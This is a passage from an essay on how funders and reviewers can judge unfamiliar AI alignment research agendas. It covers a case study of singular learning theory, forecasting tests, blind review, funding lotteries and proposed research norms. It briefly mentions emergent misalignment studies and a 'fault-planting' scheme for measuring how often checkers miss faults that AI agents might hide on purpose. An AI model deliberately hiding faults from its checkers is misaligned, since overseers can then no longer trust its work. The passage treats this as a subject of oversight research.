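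A surprising result may also be fragile. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment is sensitive to seemingly minor features of the training data. At first, a few well-behaved examples seemed to erase the misalignment almost immediately, but this was mostly an effect of response length. Once the team evened out the lengths, it could repeatedly make models misaligned.

If people who understand an agenda predict its results better than people who don't, the agenda probably contains some knowledge. Suppose supporters of the fault-planting scheme give a 70% chance that checkers will miss over a third of the real faults, and other researchers give it 20%. The Brier score, a standard penalty for forecasts, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If the checkers do miss over a third, the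 supporters' penalty is 0.3² = 0.09 and the others' is 0.8² = 0.64. The supporters could get a lower penalty once by luck, but it would be hard to dismiss if they did so on ten predictions in a row.

This takes little time. The organisers should list the real result among several plausible alternatives, so that the question doesn't reveal it. They also need results that haven't leaked, which is difficult in a field where many researchers share offices.

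### The steps applied to singular learning theory

Singular learning theory uses algebraic geometry to study statistical learning. Sumio Watanabe and others developed it over several decades, and a two-week summit presented it to alignment researchers in June 2023. Lin (2023) called it "a promising approach to AI alignment" in the announcement, *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023*. In November, Skalse (2023) argued in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that its significance was "somewhat over-hyped".

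In rough, plain terms, a neural network has more parameters than it needs, so many settings of them produce exactly the same behaviour. If a network has ten parameters and we can move along one direction without changing what it does, it effectively has nine. Where two such directions cross, it effectively has eight. The theory measures this with the learning coefficient, which is lower where more parameters are redundant. According to a theorem, an idealised learner with unlimited data will end up mostly at settings with a low coefficient. Supporters hope to use such measurements to understand what networks learn and when.

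This contains at least four claims:

- The theory shows how a model with too many parameters *can* still generalise, meaning that it does well on new data.
- It explains why real neural networks *do* generalise.
- It can detect changes in a network's internal structure during training.
- Detecting these changes will help to align AI.

Applying Watanabe's existing mathematics to alignment was new in 2023, though it had close predecessors. One was the idea that networks favour simple functions because more parameter settings produce them, which a forum commenter traced to the 1990s. Skalse had worked on a version of this idea a few years before 2023 and recommended it as the actual explanation, so he had a stake in the dispute.

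The second claim assumes that a low coefficient goes with a simple function. Skalse challenged this with a hypothetical learner that has 15 parameters and fits polynomials up to the fourth degree. He argued that it would have a lower coefficient at a complicated polynomial than at a simple one that fits the data equally well, and would therefore generalise badly. It would still satisfy all the theory's conditions, so the theory can't explain good generalisation.

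Daniel Murfet, a mathematician and leading proponent of the theory, replied in the comments on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*. He wasn't sure that the polynomial example worked as described, but agreed that one could build a learner like that. He then separated the first two claims. He thought the theory came close to settling how such models can generalise, but that it was far from explaining why neural networks in particular do. Skalse said he couldn't have put his own criticism better.

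Murfet still saw progress on the second question. In the theory, the expected error on new data is approximately

G = L₀ + (λ + ν)/n

where n is the number of data points, L₀ is roughly the error that would remain with unlimited data, λ is the learning coefficient, and ν is a related quantity called the singular fluctuation. If λ + ν is 100 and n is 1,000, the second term adds 0.1 to the error, and halving λ + ν would halve that. The formula tells us that a low λ helps, but not why networks trained on real data would have one.

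Titles caused part of the trouble. Jesse Hoogland called a post "Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick", and Liam Carroll called one "Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor". Murfet objected to little in the posts themselves, but he had met people who believed the theory had explained why neural networks obey Occam's razor, and he said the criticism of the messaging was fair. Carroll defended his title. Hardly anyone had heard of the theory, and he thought it better to grab attention first and explain later than to caveat the topic "out of existence". He may have been right that a cautious title would have attracted fewer readers, but his title also misled some people.

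Others questioned the critic's framing. Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, suggested that a table comparing what people want from the theory with what it currently provides would make the gap less surprising. This is close to the second step, and it would have saved both sides some time.

The easiest test of the assumption would be to train many small networks on the same data and check whether those with lower coefficients do better on new data. Skalse and Carroll both expected a correlation in practice, so this test might not distinguish between their views. A better test of the third claim would be to use the coefficient alone to predict when a network's structure will change, and only then look inside the network. Results from small networks may not hold for larger ones, though. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* warns that, with finite data, the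 theory's approximations could be wrong by an amount that grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

Researchers have since focused more on the third claim, which Skalse had thought promising. In AXRP's *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory* (2024), Hoogland describes using a refined version of the coefficient to find a new circuit in language models. In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (2025), he presents interpretability and alignment as the theory's two main applications. A summary of that work still credits the theory with explaining "why neural networks generalize", two years after Murfet had conceded the point. A survey of technical AI safety from December 2025 still linked to Skalse's criticism.

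On this evidence, the theory is an active agenda at the start of 2026, with some results inside real models, an overstated claim about generalisation and a benefit to alignment that is still mostly a hope. A funder could record a decision to support work on detecting structural change, give no weight to the claim about generalisation, and reconsider if simpler measurements find the same changes. Someone who rejected the whole agenda because of its titles would have missed the part that both sides thought worth pursuing.

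### Hiding names and discussing in pairs

Even careful readers can be swayed by who wrote a proposal, but a forum or funder can hide the author's name. The Danish foundation Villum Fonden has done this since 2017 in Villum Experiment, its programme for unorthodox research. Aarhus University's *A study of the influence of blind peer review* explains that the programme's reviewers also work independently. Given this setup, Madsen, Mongeon and Schneider (2025), in *Gender Disparity in Funding Rates in Double-Blind Grant Peer Review*, consider direct gender bias by the reviewers highly unlikely. If men and women still win at different rates, the cause must be something else, such as who applies or what they propose.

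Reviewers may depend heavily on an applicant's record. *Do grant proposal texts matter for funding decisions?* (Simsek, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2024) reports a field experiment run with the Dutch Research Council in a competition for early-career awards of €800,000. Half the panellists, chosen at random, saw each applicant's CV and only a short summary of the project, while the others saw the CV and the full proposal. Withholding the full proposal made no detectable difference to their rankings. Panellists may have relied mostly on the CV, or a summary may be enough to judge a project.

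Hiding names also hides a researcher's record of good work, which is evidence that they can carry out a plan. Blinding can also fail, because well-known alignment researchers are easy to recognise by their ideas. Villum Fonden asks reviewers to report whether they can identify the applicant, which at least shows how often this happens. A reasonable compromise is to hide names at triage, when an unknown author has most to lose, and reveal them before the final decision.

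Discussion between reviewers is easy to arrange, but there is little evidence that it helps. In *TASTE*, talking in pairs raised agreement only where researchers felt confident. *Could Distributed Peer Review Better Decide Grant Funding?* (Benson Marshall, Butters and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial, which compared a panel that discussed proposals together with distributed peer review, in which applicants score one another's proposals alone. The two methods led to different funding decisions. Both groups gave similar weight to each criterion and valued originality highly, so they disagreed more about which proposals were good than about what makes a proposal good.

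Discussion among reviewers is most useful for finding misreadings and checking facts. Reviewers should record a score before they talk, so the funder can see what the discussion changed.

### One enthusiastic reviewer, or a lottery

Averaging scores penalises a proposal that one reviewer loves and another dislikes. Villum Experiment therefore gives every reviewer a "golden ticket", which can get one proposal funded regardless of the other scores. Under the review form (Villum Fonden, 2022), reviewers may use the ticket only for a "truly extraordinary" application and must give a written reason, and the foundation promises only to try to fund their choice. Feliciani, in *Wildcard in the review panel*, recommends golden tickets for risky, innovative or niche projects that a reviewer expects the others to undervalue.

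A ticket may fund a project that the other reviewers were right to score low. If ten reviewers each have a ticket and there is money for 20 grants, single opinions could decide half of them. Reviewers might also use their tickets for friends, which is a good reason to hide applicants' names. A funder could start with one or two tickets per round and later compare the projects they fund with the ones that won on their scores.

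Carson and colleagues found support for a milder version. They showed biomedical researchers real project abstracts with invented review scores and asked which projects they would fund. The researchers would accept an average score 0.1 points lower, on a nine-point scale, if the variance of the scores was higher by one. At that rate, the researchers would value a proposal with scores of 9, 9 and 3 (average 7, variance 8) as much as one that everybody rates 7.8.

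In an experiment by Carson and colleagues, researchers closest to a project's subject were the most willing to fund one that divided reviewers. Using their preferences would change about one funding decision in ten. Participants gave similar weight to good and bad reviews, so Carson and colleagues saw less need for a rule that lets one enthusiastic reviewer overrule the others. But the experiment measured scientists' preferences, not which projects succeeded.

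A partial lottery chooses at random among the applications in the middle of the list, which reviewers can't rank. Suppose a funder has 100 applications and money for 20. It could fund the 8 that every reviewer rated highly, reject the 60 weakest and draw the other 12 from the remaining 32. Ayoubi and his co-authors, who studied the Swiss grants, mention lotteries as one remedy that several funders already use. They also mention putting people from other disciplines on panels, since specialists are good at spotting flaws but can miss benefits. They give no trial results for either remedy.

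The best argument for a lottery is that luck already decides many cases. Stafford, one of the people who ran that trial, concludes in *Distributed Peer Review* that selection for funding is "fundamentally unstable". Using an open draw is more honest about this and saves the hours reviewers spend on fine distinctions. It also creates a fair experiment. The 12 winners and 20 losers differ only by chance, so the funder can later compare them to see what the money achieved. RoRI's *The experimental research funder's handbook* encourages funders to test their own methods in this way.

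However, a lottery doesn't help an agenda that reviewers put among the weakest 60, so reviewers who misjudge unfamiliar agendas badly enough will still exclude good ones.

### Judging finished work

Funders could also wait for results. *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2021) presents a mathematical model in which an experiment is more valuable the more it changes what people believe. In one example, 70% of researchers are almost certain that Mars has no life, and 30% are equally certain that it has life. A definitive experiment is worth 1 to each researcher it proves wrong and 0 to everyone else.

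If 70% of researchers believe there is no life and 30% believe there is, a researcher in the majority expects the published result to change the minds of 30% of her colleagues, so she values it at 0.3. A researcher in the minority values it at 0.7. Both can benefit from the experiment because other people disagree with them. Grant reviewers have to judge before the result is known. If each reviewer asks how much they would learn themselves, they all expect to be proved right and value the experiment at zero. If they ask how much the whole community would learn, the average value is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42.

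Changing that question on a review form takes almost no effort, and it seems particularly useful in alignment, where researchers hold confident and conflicting views. But a reviewer from a distant field may not know what the community believes. Gross and Bergstrom see this as a reason to let panels talk, since discussion reveals where people disagree.

The paper concludes that proposals will always be more cautious than the work that gets into prestigious journals. It cites a survey of scientists who received rapid grants for Covid-19 research. With steady, unconstrained funding, 78% said they would change their research direction a lot, and 44% said they would pursue hypotheses that others think unlikely.

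The model depends on everyone agreeing on what each possible result would mean, and alignment researchers often don't. An experiment on today's AI systems may convince one person and seem irrelevant to another who worries about much more capable systems. When that happens, finished work will change fewer minds than the model predicts. Judging work by its results also encourages researchers to report only the surprising ones, which is why some journals now accept studies before the results are in.

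Authors bear the larger cost because they have to fund the work before anyone rewards it. This is easier for someone with a salary from an AI company than for an unknown newcomer. A funder can reduce the problem by giving many small grants for first tests, then a few large ones to agendas that get good results. For a theoretical agenda, the first test might be a worked example or a proof of one simple case.

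### Navaie's code of research norms

Funders who judge results need to know which ones to trust. In July 2026 Navaie proposed a code of eight principles for alignment research, including open data and methods, full reporting of failed experiments, independent verification and a written list of what remains uncertain. He based the case for independent verification mainly on his pilot study of ten papers, none of which cited any.

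The code sets stricter requirements for researchers as the stakes rise. Early conceptual work need only label its conjectures, disclose conflicts of interest and include a short list of uncertainties. A claim that a method reduces catastrophic risk would need an independent replication or a serious outside attempt to break the method. This is sensible for unfamiliar agendas, which would otherwise have to meet a standard that established ones haven't met either.

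Navaie suggests that funders spend 5–10% of their safety research budgets on attempts to refute prominent claims. A lottery would pick some of the most important claims for verification, so that laboratories couldn't steer checkers away from weak results. For research too dangerous to publish, a committee that includes an outside expert would record what the authors withheld and why.

Nobody has shown that following the code makes research more reliable, and Navaie says it should count as a proposal until somebody does. He scored eight well-known papers against it, but a second person scored only three of them. He also writes that independent verification scored near zero in every group of papers, but in his table three of the four groups average between 0.75 and 1 out of 2, where 1 means partly meeting the standard. Written uncertainty lists did score zero in every group.

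The other problem is that a laboratory adopting the code alone takes on extra work that its competitors avoid, so Navaie expects adoption to depend on conferences, funders or regulators. Large organisations can also handle more paperwork than an independent researcher can. A funder that wants unfamiliar agendas should therefore pay for the verification it asks for.

### What authors can do

Authors can do much of the reader's work in advance by stating the nearest earlier work, the exact difference and what would prove them wrong. The fault-planting group could open its proposal like this:

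> Software engineers have planted bugs since the 1970s to estimate how many real bugs they miss. We apply the method to AI agents, which may hide their faults on purpose. We will have failed if checkers find planted faults much more often than real ones in work where we already know every fault.

Citing the nearest earlier paper gives up the claim to a new method and leaves a smaller claim that a reader can check in minutes. It also makes the proposal harder to dismiss as fifty years old, because the authors have already acknowledged its age. ICLR's reviewers checked authors' accounts of earlier work anyway, so an author gains little by leaving that paper out.

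"Much more often" is still too vague, so the group should replace it with a number before starting. Researchers proposing a theoretical agenda may not be able to name an experiment, but they can say which step of the argument matters most and what kind of counterexample would refute it. If Hoogland and Carroll had said at the top of their posts that the theory showed how networks *can* generalise and not why they *do*, Skalse would have had much less to correct.

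The nearest work is hard to find when it goes by another name. Before publishing, an author can send the plain restatement to one person in each of two neighbouring fields and ask whether they have seen the idea before. A busy alignment researcher may not reply to an unknown author, but a software tester who recognises the method can answer easily.
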